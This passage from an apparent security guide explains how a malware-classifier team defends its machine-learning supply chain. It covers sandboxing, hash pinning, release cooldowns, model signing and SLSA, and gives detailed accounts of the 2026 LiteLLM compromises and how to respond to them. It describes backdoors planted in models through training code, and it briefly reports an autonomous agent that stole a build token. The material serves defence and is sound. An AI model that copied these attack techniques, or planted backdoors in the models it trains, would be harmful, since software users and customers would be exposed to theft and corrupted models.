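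Research code usually needs the internet to install packages and download data, so the team works in two stages. It first downloads everything on a machine that holds no samples or keys. It then copies the files into the sandbox, where it installs the packages and trains the model offline. A script that tries to download something halfway through will fail, and somebody has to work out what is missing. The sandbox also needs its own graphics processors if the model is large. Based on the team's earlier figures, isolation is worth its cost over most of the estimated range.

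But a sandbox protects only the machine that runs the training code. The team takes the trained model out of the sandbox, along with any backdoor the code put in it. When the team deploys the classifier, the harm from a backdoor reaches every customer.

The model can also carry stolen information out, as in Li and colleagues' attack, so blocking network access may only delay a theft until the model is in use.

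The team should therefore trust a model trained in the sandbox no more than the code that trained it. The team can use such a model for experiments, but needs another reason to trust it before giving it to customers.

### Separate experimental and production environments

The team can separate experiments from production by using different machines, accounts and storage for each. A program in the experimental environment then can't read the key for publishing the classifier or overwrite the production model. Any experimental token it steals from an engineer won't work in production.

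People can still carry the harm across the separation, as the second engineer did when he copied the filter and training loop into the team's codebase. No firewall would have stopped him, so the separation also needs a rule about what may cross and a person who checks it. For models, NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend a registry, which lists the exact versions that somebody has verified, tested and approved. The production pipeline can reject any model that isn't on the list.

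Running two environments costs money, and engineers have to wait for approvals. In a team of six, the person who approves a request may also be the person who made it, so the team should at least require a second person to approve it.

### Pinning by hash

A requirements file can list each package's exact version and the hash of the file that pip should install. In hash-checking mode, pip won't install a file that doesn't match its listed hash, or any package without a listed hash, including dependencies.

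A project that pins its dependencies doesn't install an attacker's malicious new release. Checking hashes also stops the kind of substitution that affected PyTorch's nightly build, if the team recorded the hash of the genuine package. Pinning only the version number is weaker because two package indexes can offer different files with the same name and version.

Pinning doesn't help if the package is already malicious when the team pins it. Someone who pinned skytext, the package behind ChocoPoC, would have installed the same malware every time. A hash also covers only one file, so if a package's build script downloads something else, pip doesn't check that download.

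Models need pins as well, because an attacker who takes over a publisher's account can replace the current version. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel scanned the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub and found 1,668 that use the transformers library. They classed 1,618 as unsafe, 48 as partially safe and two as safe. To count as safe, a script had to name a commit by its hash rather than by a movable label such as "v1.0.0".

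The 1,618 make up 97% of the total, although the headline figure is 99%. Luke Hinds, founder of the security company Red Dot Rocket, and Fabian Kammel, an independent researcher, published the undated study themselves. They also wrote a check for Bandit, a free code scanner, that detects this problem, so they have some interest in drawing attention to it. Their program read the code without running it, which makes it hard to tell a line in a product from one in an old example. They counted missing pins, not attacks. But even if many of the flagged lines never run, very few popular projects seem to pin their models consistently.

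Pinning only direct dependencies can increase a project's exposure to malicious updates. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) simulated how the dependencies of JavaScript projects changed over 12 months. They found this effect in projects with at least 498 direct and indirect dependencies, which made up 26% of the GitHub repositories they studied. They attribute it to the way npm, JavaScript's package manager, chooses versions. Unlike pip, npm can install several versions of a package side by side, so the result may not apply to Python. Still, a team that pins only the packages named in requirements.txt leaves the rest free to change, which pip's hash-checking mode prevents.

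The main drawback of pinning is that fixes stop arriving. *PyPitfall* (2025) analysed 378,573 packages on PyPI and found that 4,655 explicitly require a version of another package that has a known vulnerability. Somebody on the team has to check the pinned versions for new vulnerabilities and update them, ideally after reading what changed.

### Waiting before installing new releases

When the team does update a package, it can refuse releases less than, say, seven days old, which gives other people time to find and remove malicious ones. Pip can do this because PyPI records each file's upload time. According to InfoQ's *Pip 26.1 Ships Dependency Cooldowns and Experimental Lockfile Support* (2026), pip 26.1 added the waiting period along with experimental support for a standard file that records a project's exact dependencies. The two work well together because the waiting period limits which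 versions the team can choose and the file then fixes the choice.

William Woodruff argued for the practice in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025). *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) recounts that he examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight lasted less than a week. The sample is small and can't include attacks that nobody has noticed. Woodruff says that waiting won't stop every attacker.

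It probably wouldn't have stopped ChocoPoC. People were downloading skytext by 5 May 2026, seven weeks before YesWeHack's staff found the malware. A package that only corrupts models might go undetected for much longer, because it needn't do anything a malware scanner would recognise.

Waiting also delays security fixes. Real Python warns that attackers now exploit some flaws within hours of a fix. Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates, therefore exempts security updates from its waiting period. A team that uses pip alone has to make such exceptions itself. Someone also has to confirm that the release is a security fix, since an attacker could describe a malicious release as one.

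*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that, between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot (9%) set a waiting period before it proposes updates to newly released versions. Most chose seven days, and none had dropped the wait entirely by the end of that period. This suggests that maintainers can tolerate the delay, but the study didn't measure whether it stopped any attacks. Dependabot has since made a three-day wait the default.

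*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that cooldowns depend on less careful people getting hacked first. It proposes that package indexes instead hold every new release for a few days while scanners examine it, which would protect everyone, including people who have never heard of cooldowns. The objection is weaker if scanners find the malware before anyone installs it. The malware team also can't carry out the proposal itself, because it can't change how PyPI works.

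According to the same article, a single installation outside the project's settings bypasses the wait. The team can put the setting in pip's general configuration on every machine, but an engineer who uses uv, another Python installer, needs a separate setting. The build job has another gap because Dependabot measures the age of GitHub's build tools from the date of the underlying commit, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day check.

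### Weight formats that hold no code

Storing weights in a format such as safetensors removes the danger of a malicious pickle, but it doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights or protect the machine from malicious code in separate Python files that define the model.

NCSC-NZ and its partners say that safe formats rarely have significant downsides. The main drawback is having to convert weights that are available only as a pickle. Somebody has to open the pickle once to save the weights in a safe format, and should do so in the sandbox.

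### Signing models and recording how they were trained

A digital signature lets a user check that a file came from the holder of a particular key or account and that nobody has changed it since. Provenance adds verifiable evidence of the source and process that produced the file. A hash can show that the file hasn't changed, but only if the user gets the hash from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because an attacker who can replace a model on a website can probably replace the hash printed next to it.

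*Machine learning models have a supply chain problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, ICML 2025) argues that publishers should sign their models. Its diagram of the supply chain shows several places where an attacker could interfere, from the training code to the site that hosts the finished model. Signing mainly protects against someone replacing the model after training. The paper calls signing a first step that provides "a basic notion of integrity".

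They recommend Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. The publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate valid for a few minutes, so nobody has to guard a long-term key. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log, where the publisher can look for signatures they didn't make. Signing takes time mainly because the files must be hashed. In the researchers' tests on a powerful machine, hashing and signing took about 1.5 seconds for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 32 minutes for one with 405 billion.

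They also want trainers to publish a short cryptographic value calculated from the training data. The trainer could later use it to prove that a certain item was or wasn't in the dataset, without revealing the rest. The value alone doesn't prove that the trainer used that dataset, and it doesn't cover the training code, so it wouldn't expose a malicious loss function.

Signatures help only if somebody checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue, but users have to set up the check on downloads themselves. The signature also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and wrapper code, which publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the whole package and checking it whenever the model runs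 would prevent that attack.

### The SLSA levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for judging how far to trust provenance. SLSA's *Build* track defines four levels:

| Level | What the producer needs | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | A record of the build process | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit | Anyone can forge the record |
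| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build | Tampering during the build |
| 3 | A hardened service that keeps builds apart and hides the signing key from the build's own steps | Most tampering during the build | Malicious source code |

Few research repositories will reach even level 1, because their authors publish source code without building a package. The levels are more useful for judging the team's dependencies and improving its own releases. The team's build job installs other people's packages while holding the key for publishing the classifier. Keeping that key out of the job would be similar to what level 3 requires for the key that signs the provenance.

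Version 1.2 of SLSA also covers source code in a separate track. Level 2 of that track covers history and provenance, and level 3 covers the continuous enforcement of technical controls. These measures could show that a change went through a project's normal process.

A signature shows who built a file, not that the file is harmless. SLSA's own text supports this, because a draft of its source track leaves it to the repository's owner to decide what the software is for, and the framework gives the owner sole control over how changes get in. If the defence's developers had added a backdoor themselves, a level 3 build would have produced accurate provenance for a malicious package. An attacker who takes over a project's normal release process can also get a valid signature.

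Provenance is still useful despite this limit. If the team has reviewed a particular commit, reliable provenance can show that a package came from that commit, so the team knows that its review applies to the package. Without provenance, the team may install a package built from code it hasn't reviewed.

The team can also keep provenance for its own classifier by recording the commit, package hashes, training data and settings for every release. If somebody later finds a backdoor in the defence, the team can tell which releases it affects. This takes little work once the pipeline creates the record automatically.

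### The controls compared

| Control | Effect on harm to the machine | Effect on harm to the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the method from the paper | Removes the repository's code, but not other packages | The same | Weeks of work that may fail |
| Sandbox without credentials | Leaves malware little to steal | None | A separate machine |
| Blocked outgoing network | Stops direct theft of data | None, and the model may carry data out | Downloading everything in advance |
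| Separate environments | Keep experiments away from production keys | Help only if somebody checks the code and models that cross over | Duplicate systems and slower releases |
| Pinning by hash | Stops later changes | The same | Regular updates |
| Waiting period | Stops releases that others discover in time | Probably little, since such attacks are hard to notice | Late security fixes |
| Weights without code | Stops code hidden in the weights file | None | Conversion |
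| Signed provenance | Exposes a replaced file | The same, but not a backdoor in the original | Setting up and checking signatures |
| Comparing the loss with the paper | Little | Can find a malicious loss function | Two days for a specialist |

Only the first and last of these controls address a backdoor that was in the repository from the start, so a team that adopted all the others could still deliver a corrupted model.

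### What the malware team chooses

The team keeps to the decisions it made after the examination. It uses the 180 copied lines in production, but not commit 7c41e0b or the authors' weights. It runs new repositories, including the archived copy of the defence, on an isolated virtual machine with no credentials and no outgoing network access.

In production, the team pins every package by hash and waits seven days before adopting a new release, although the owner of the assessment can approve a security fix sooner. It saves its own models in safetensors. The second engineer takes over the build job, which previously had no owner. He moves the publishing key to a separate job that installs no outside packages and only signs the finished classifier. The company also asks its insurer to cover the cost of investigating stolen credentials.

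The team puts off full SLSA compliance because it would have to rebuild much of its release process. It also decides against rewriting the defence, since three weeks of work would replace only 180 lines and the same packages would remain. These decisions leave four main risks:

| Residual risk | Why the team accepts it | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Malware escapes from the virtual machine | It would need a serious flaw in the virtual machine software, and the host holds no keys | Owner of the assessment |
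| A malicious release goes unnoticed for more than seven days | A longer wait would delay more fixes, and the publishing key is out of reach | Owner of the assessment |
| The reviewer missed a backdoor in the copied lines | The code is short and matches the paper, and the team considers poisoned samples a greater danger | Owner of the assessment and chief executive |
| A production package secretly alters training | The team can't review every package and knows of no reliable test | Owner of the assessment and chief executive |

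The chief executive signs for the last two because the loss could affect every customer and nobody can estimate how likely it is. The entry for the copied lines must therefore make sense to someone who has never trained a model: "We use a small piece of other people's code to train our product. If we have missed something hidden in it, an attacker's malware could get past the product at every customer." Each signature expires on 1 April 2027, the date of the next review, or earlier if the code changes.

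The chief executive can also refuse. The team would then remove the copied lines and retrain the classifier without the defence, and somebody would have to sign to accept the risk of poisoned samples instead.

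## Repeating the assessment after updates and incidents

The malware team's next review is on 1 April 2027, but its dependencies can change at any time before then. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, and both times the versions were gone within hours. LiteLLM also works as a gateway that passes requests from many programs to many providers, so it often has access to the keys for all those providers. Some teams run it without choosing to, because agent frameworks and other tools install it as a dependency.

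### March 2026: a key stolen through a security scanner

The March attack began with Trivy, the scanner that Rani and Rossow used to check research artifacts for vulnerable packages. SOCRadar (2026) reports that in late February an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfigured build job in Trivy's repository and obtained a token with wide permissions. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua's later explanation that the replacement took a few days and that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials.

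On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on the tool that runs Trivy in GitHub build jobs. Projects that referred to the tool by one of the changed labels then ran the attackers' code.

LiteLLM's build job used Trivy without pinning its version, as a responder recounts in HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The job also had access to LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token, which the malicious version of Trivy sent to the attackers. They uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 13 minutes later. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program imported LiteLLM, while 1.82.8 added a start-up file that ran whenever Python started.

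That start-up file led to the attack's discovery. Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, had just installed LiteLLM when his computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware started a new Python process, which ran the start-up file again, which started another process, and so on. Without this bug in the malware, the attack might have gone undetected for much longer.

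The attackers also interfered with the warnings. Updates in FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) record that hundreds of bots spammed the public GitHub discussion of the malware, and that the project owner's account closed the discussion as "not planned". Anyone who checked only LiteLLM's GitHub page could have concluded that nothing was wrong.

Accounts of the exposure time differ. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. HackerNoon's responder gives 45 minutes, but Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, say LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the library between 10:39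 and 16:00 that they may be affected. A team searching its records should use the longest of these periods, since checking a few extra hours takes little work.

People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made file for starting a container) were not affected. The image's requirements file pins its dependencies, so the build didn't fetch the new packages from PyPI. People who built their own images that day with an unpinned `pip install litellm` could have fetched them.

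The stolen data surfaced in August. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) describes an archive of 433,909 files. The security company Hudson Rock found that it held data from build machines linked to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, another security company, reached a similar total but stressed that it had counted exposed organisations, not confirmed break-ins. Many files contained passwords and keys that appeared to work but nothing to identify their owner, so a victim can't count on a warning from whoever finds its data.

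### October 2026: a malicious release from the official pipeline

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, adding protections listed in IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. The project released from a private repository, signed its container images and made version labels unchangeable. It used Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a particular build workflow instead of from anyone with a long-lived token. Only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish.

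On 21 October an attacker nevertheless published LiteLLM 1.107.0 with malware in it. LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker had found GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal system. Two days later it published a different explanation, and LiteLLM's incident reports now warn that some of the first day's assumptions were wrong or incomplete. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the later account:

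1. On 27 May, a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents went into a public repository. LiteLLM's staff noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token from it. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave access to every repository.
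3. The attacker added build jobs that stole secrets, and so obtained the tokens of two engineers.
4. On 21 October, the attacker used one engineer's token to start a release and the other's to approve it.

The last step worked because LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule that week. It let any two engineers release a version so that it could send customers bug fixes every day. The attacker had the two accounts that approval still required.

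According to IT-Administrator, the attacker also switched off branch protection and altered the release workflow, which then fetched code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm. The real repository, BerriAI/litellm, has no hyphen in its name.

The evidence for this account is good. LiteLLM confirms that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that build records for the container image show the lookalike repository as the source. The official source code for 1.107.0 on GitHub contains no malware, which is consistent with the pipeline having taken its code from elsewhere. Because the build records are for the container image, they are less direct evidence for the packages on PyPI.

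The two attacks would have had different results in the usual checks:

| Check | March packages | October release |
|---|---|---|
| The file matches the hash on PyPI | Pass | Pass |
| The official pipeline produced the file | Fail, because the attackers uploaded it directly | Pass |
| The project's signature on the container image is valid | Does not apply, because the official image was clean | Pass |
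| The recorded source is exactly the official repository | No official build to check | Fail for the container image |
| The contents match the official source code | Fail | Fail |
| The version is at least seven days old | Fail | Fail |

A person reading the build record might easily have overlooked the hyphen, so a program should compare the repository's name with the expected one. Comparing the package's contents with the source is more work. In March, LiteLLM checked every release since 1.78.0 against its source code on GitHub. By October some of the library was in Rust, a language that developers compile before release, so users couldn't compare all of it with the source line by line. But a list of files would have been enough to raise suspicion. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that the attacker had added three files, cook.pth, cook.py and sitecustomize.py.

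*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's analysis of the malware, describes how it stole credentials through Python's start-up files and loaded further code from elsewhere. The malware looked for cloud keys, SSH keys, browser passwords and the login files of AI coding assistants. It also tried to read the providers' keys from the LiteLLM gateway's database.

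Several security companies detected the malware within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid, but the package stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. Docker Hub, the main public site for container images, served infected images for just over two and a half hours. The labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to them, so the Docker users who were unaffected in March could be infected this time.

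The Vanguard USA cites an estimate that the malicious version of LiteLLM was downloaded about 49,000 times from PyPI. Help Net Security reports that LiteLLM normally gets about 23 million downloads a week. At an even rate, that would be roughly 230,000 in the time before PyPI's quarantine, so perhaps four in five downloads were of other versions, probably in large part because users had pinned them.

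LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October and stopped using a stored key in November, so an attacker can no longer steal a long-term signing key from it. The change wouldn't have stopped the October release, however, because the real pipeline signed it.

### What a scheduled review can catch

Suppose that a team reviews its risks every 91 days, or about once a quarter, and that a malicious release is available for two hours. The chance that the moment of the review falls within those two hours is

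2 ÷ (91 × 24) = 2 ÷ 2,184 ≈ 0.09%

Even a well-timed review in October would probably have found nothing, because the team would have seen a new version with a valid signature and perhaps no public warning yet.

Some of the weaknesses behind the attacks lasted much longer than the malicious releases:

| Situation | Duration | Chance that a quarterly review falls within it |
|---|---|---|
| March packages on PyPI, by LiteLLM's account | 40 minutes | 0.03% |
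| October package on PyPI | 1 hour 44 minutes | 0.08% |
| October images on Docker Hub | 2 hours 33 minutes | 0.12% |
| From the malicious Trivy release to the first malicious LiteLLM release | 5 days | 5% |
| From Aqua's first disclosure to the malicious Trivy release | 18 days | 20% |
| From the leak of LiteLLM's master key to its use | 136 days | 100% |

Quarterly reviews at LiteLLM would have given a reviewer at least one chance to find the leaked key. The reviewer would have had to test whether the key still worked, because the record already showed that somebody had asked for it to be revoked. Formal audits may not go into this much detail. When LiteLLM (2026) announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report on 8 September, the key had been public for more than three months. In this type of report, an outside auditor assesses how well a company's controls worked over some period. It covers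 selected systems, so the auditor may never have looked at the experimental platform.

The malware team couldn't have revoked LiteLLM's key, but its own scheduled review can reduce the damage from other people's mistakes, mainly in three ways.

Limiting credentials comes first. If LiteLLM had run its scanner in a job without the publishing token, the malicious version of Trivy could not have stolen the token from that job. The malware team has moved its publishing key out of the build job, but a malicious update to its own scanner could still steal whatever else that job can read. Reviewers should ask why the scanner needs that access and why nobody has pinned its version.

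The team's seven-day waiting period would also have helped. Both malicious LiteLLM releases were removed on the day they came out, so the wait would have kept them out of any environment where pip enforced it. But the pip setting doesn't affect container images or a scanner that updates itself, so the review should list every way new code arrives and check that each has a delay or a pin.

The third is a searchable inventory. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, the Python package for using Mistral's language models. LiteLLM announced the next day that its software didn't use the package because it contacted Mistral's service directly. The malware team should be able to determine within minutes whether it uses a compromised package. Public advisories can help, because some are machine-readable. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), for example, lists the two malicious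 LiteLLM versions from March, and a script can compare them with the team's inventory.

A scheduled review can also reveal an infection that everyone missed. PyPI can remove a malicious package from its site but not from machines that already have it. If nobody on the malware team noticed the March warnings, the team could use a June review to compare the packages installed since the last review with the advisories published since then. It would then be replacing stolen keys about two months before the archive was discovered.

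### Other compromises in 2026, and PyPI's new rule

Attackers compromised other AI libraries besides LiteLLM in 2026. PyTorch Lightning, which organises the training loops of PyTorch models, was compromised in April, and Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, in November. The Lightning case is particularly relevant to teams that train models, because malicious code in such a library could corrupt a model as well as steal keys.

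With the mistralai package, that makes five incidents between March and November. A team on a quarterly schedule would have held about three reviews in that time.

In July 2026, PyPI restricted the addition of files to old releases. Before that, an attacker with a stolen publishing token could add a malicious file to a version that people had trusted for years, and only teams that pinned by hash were sure to reject the file. An attacker with a stolen token can still publish a new version, as happened in both attacks on LiteLLM.

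### Events that should trigger a reassessment

Reassessing only on a fixed schedule is too slow, so the team should also reassess after certain events. Most of these reassessments can cover only the inventory entries that the event affects.

| Event | What the team should ask |
|---|---|
| An engineer adds a dependency or a build tool | Which credentials can it read, and who has pinned its version? |
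| A project changes its maintainers | Did the previous maintainers announce the change somewhere other than the project's own page? |
| Code moves from experiment to production | Has somebody read this exact version, and where does its output go? |
| Someone discloses an incident | Does the inventory contain the package, or any tool that uses it? |
| A machine receives new credentials | Which programs on the machine can now read them, and could a narrower key do the same job? |
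| Someone relaxes a control | When does the exception end, and what could a thief with one or two stolen accounts do until then? |

A change of maintainer is hard to interpret. After the March attack, LiteLLM appointed new people to publish its packages as a sensible precaution, but from outside this could have looked like a takeover. The team should pause updates until it knows whether a change is legitimate.

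The question about new credentials would have been useful at LiteLLM. The agent platform only needed to suggest code changes, but its token gave it owner access to all the repositories. A narrower token would have left the attacker with much less to steal.

A disclosed incident is the most urgent reason to repeat the assessment. LiteLLM's malicious packages appeared five days after the malicious Trivy release. A project that had run Trivy during those five days could have prevented the next step of the attack by revoking every credential its build job could read. Somebody who can act has to hear about the incident in time, so the malware team should subscribe to advisories for the packages in its inventory and name a second person to read them when the first is away.

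### Responding in the right order

Suppose the malware team labels new samples with a tool that starts LiteLLM from a container image. The team's settings identify the image only as "main-stable". One Wednesday, the tool starts a malicious release like 1.107.0 on the training machine, and the team reads the warning that evening. It should find the affected machines, isolate them, revoke the credentials all at once, rebuild the machines, and then decide what to do about its models.

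To find the affected machines, the team needs to know which image the tool started, but the inventory shows only where the tool runs. Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* points out that a label such as "latest" in a settings file doesn't identify the image, because the label can be moved to a different one. The team needs the log of what started and the image's exact identifier, which it can compare with the hashes in LiteLLM's report.

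Running pip to look for the package is unsafe because it could start the malware again. LiteLLM nevertheless suggested `pip show litellm` as a check in its March notice. In October, it advised deleting the malicious files from the command line before using Python, and warned that a machine without those files isn't necessarily clean.

A search of old build logs can miss affected jobs. LiteLLM's March notice included a script, written by a member of the public, that searches the logs of GitHub build jobs for the malicious version numbers. Its default search ends at 12:44 UTC, although LiteLLM's own list of possibly affected users extends to 16:00. The script also skips any job whose log is missing. The October attacker deleted logs, so the team should record such a job as "unknown", not as clean. It should also keep copies of its logs where the build job's account can't delete them.

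The team disconnects each affected machine from the network and stops the nightly retraining so that no new model reaches customers. It keeps a copy of the disk for investigators. The team has to act quickly because thieves use stolen credentials quickly. In October, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud keys within about four and a half hours to see which AI models they could use at the victims' expense.

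**Revoking credentials together.** Revoking a credential makes it stop working, and rotating it means replacing it with a new one. Aqua's experience shows why the timing of the two matters. Suppose an attacker has key A, which gives access to the place where the team stores its other keys. The team replaces key B on Monday and key A on Wednesday. On Tuesday, the attacker uses A to copy the new B, so the attacker still has a working key after the team has replaced both.

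The team should therefore revoke all the keys that the affected machines could read before it creates any replacements. The inventory lists these keys in its "credentials within reach" field. Programs that rely on the keys will fail until they get new ones, so people will be tempted to replace the keys one by one. Someone should also test that each old key has stopped working. LiteLLM's master key was on a list for revocation but still worked in October.

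If the team can't find all the affected machines quickly, it should revoke the old keys anyway and wait before issuing new ones, because malware still on a machine will soon steal any new key stored there.

Uninstalling the package may leave other malware behind. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the March malware could install a background service that kept fetching new programs, and that it tried to spread to every machine in a cluster. The team should wipe the training machine and rebuild it from files that predate the incident, with packages pinned to versions it has checked. The machine should receive new keys only after the rebuild. If the old keys still work at that point, the attacker could use them to get back in.

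### Deciding which models to retrain

The published analyses describe the malware in LiteLLM as stealing credentials, and none reports that it changed a model. But the October version also checked a GitHub page every hour for new code to download and run. The attacker could have used this to do anything on an infected machine, including altering a training run. Analyzing the original package can't show what the malware downloaded later.

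The risk to the malware team's models begins when the team's machine first runs the malicious release and lasts until the team has revoked the keys and rebuilt the machine, even if PyPI or Docker Hub removes the release sooner. An infected machine that goes unnoticed for two months may produce 60 nightly models.

The team can use its record of each release to sort the models into groups:

| Model | Decision | Reason |
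|---|---|---|
| Finished before the infection, with a hash that matches a record kept elsewhere | Keep | Nobody has changed the file since |
| Trained on the infected machine | Retrain on the rebuilt machine | Malicious code can alter training in memory and leave the files on disk unchanged |
| Trained on a clean machine, but from samples or code that a stolen key could change | Compare the samples and code with earlier hashes, and retrain if they differ or no hashes exist | The attacker could have poisoned the data or edited the training loop |

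Retraining with the same samples isn't enough if the attacker could have changed them. Before retraining, the team has to restore the sample store from a copy made before the infection, then check where newer samples came from before adding them.

Models from the second group may already have reached customers. The team can withdraw them and send out the last model from the first group while it retrains. That model will miss some recent malware, and more as it ages. Going back is an easy choice if the infection lasted one day, but if it lasted two months, the owner of the assessment has to compare the harm from an outdated classifier with the chance that somebody altered the newer ones. There is still no base rate for such tampering.
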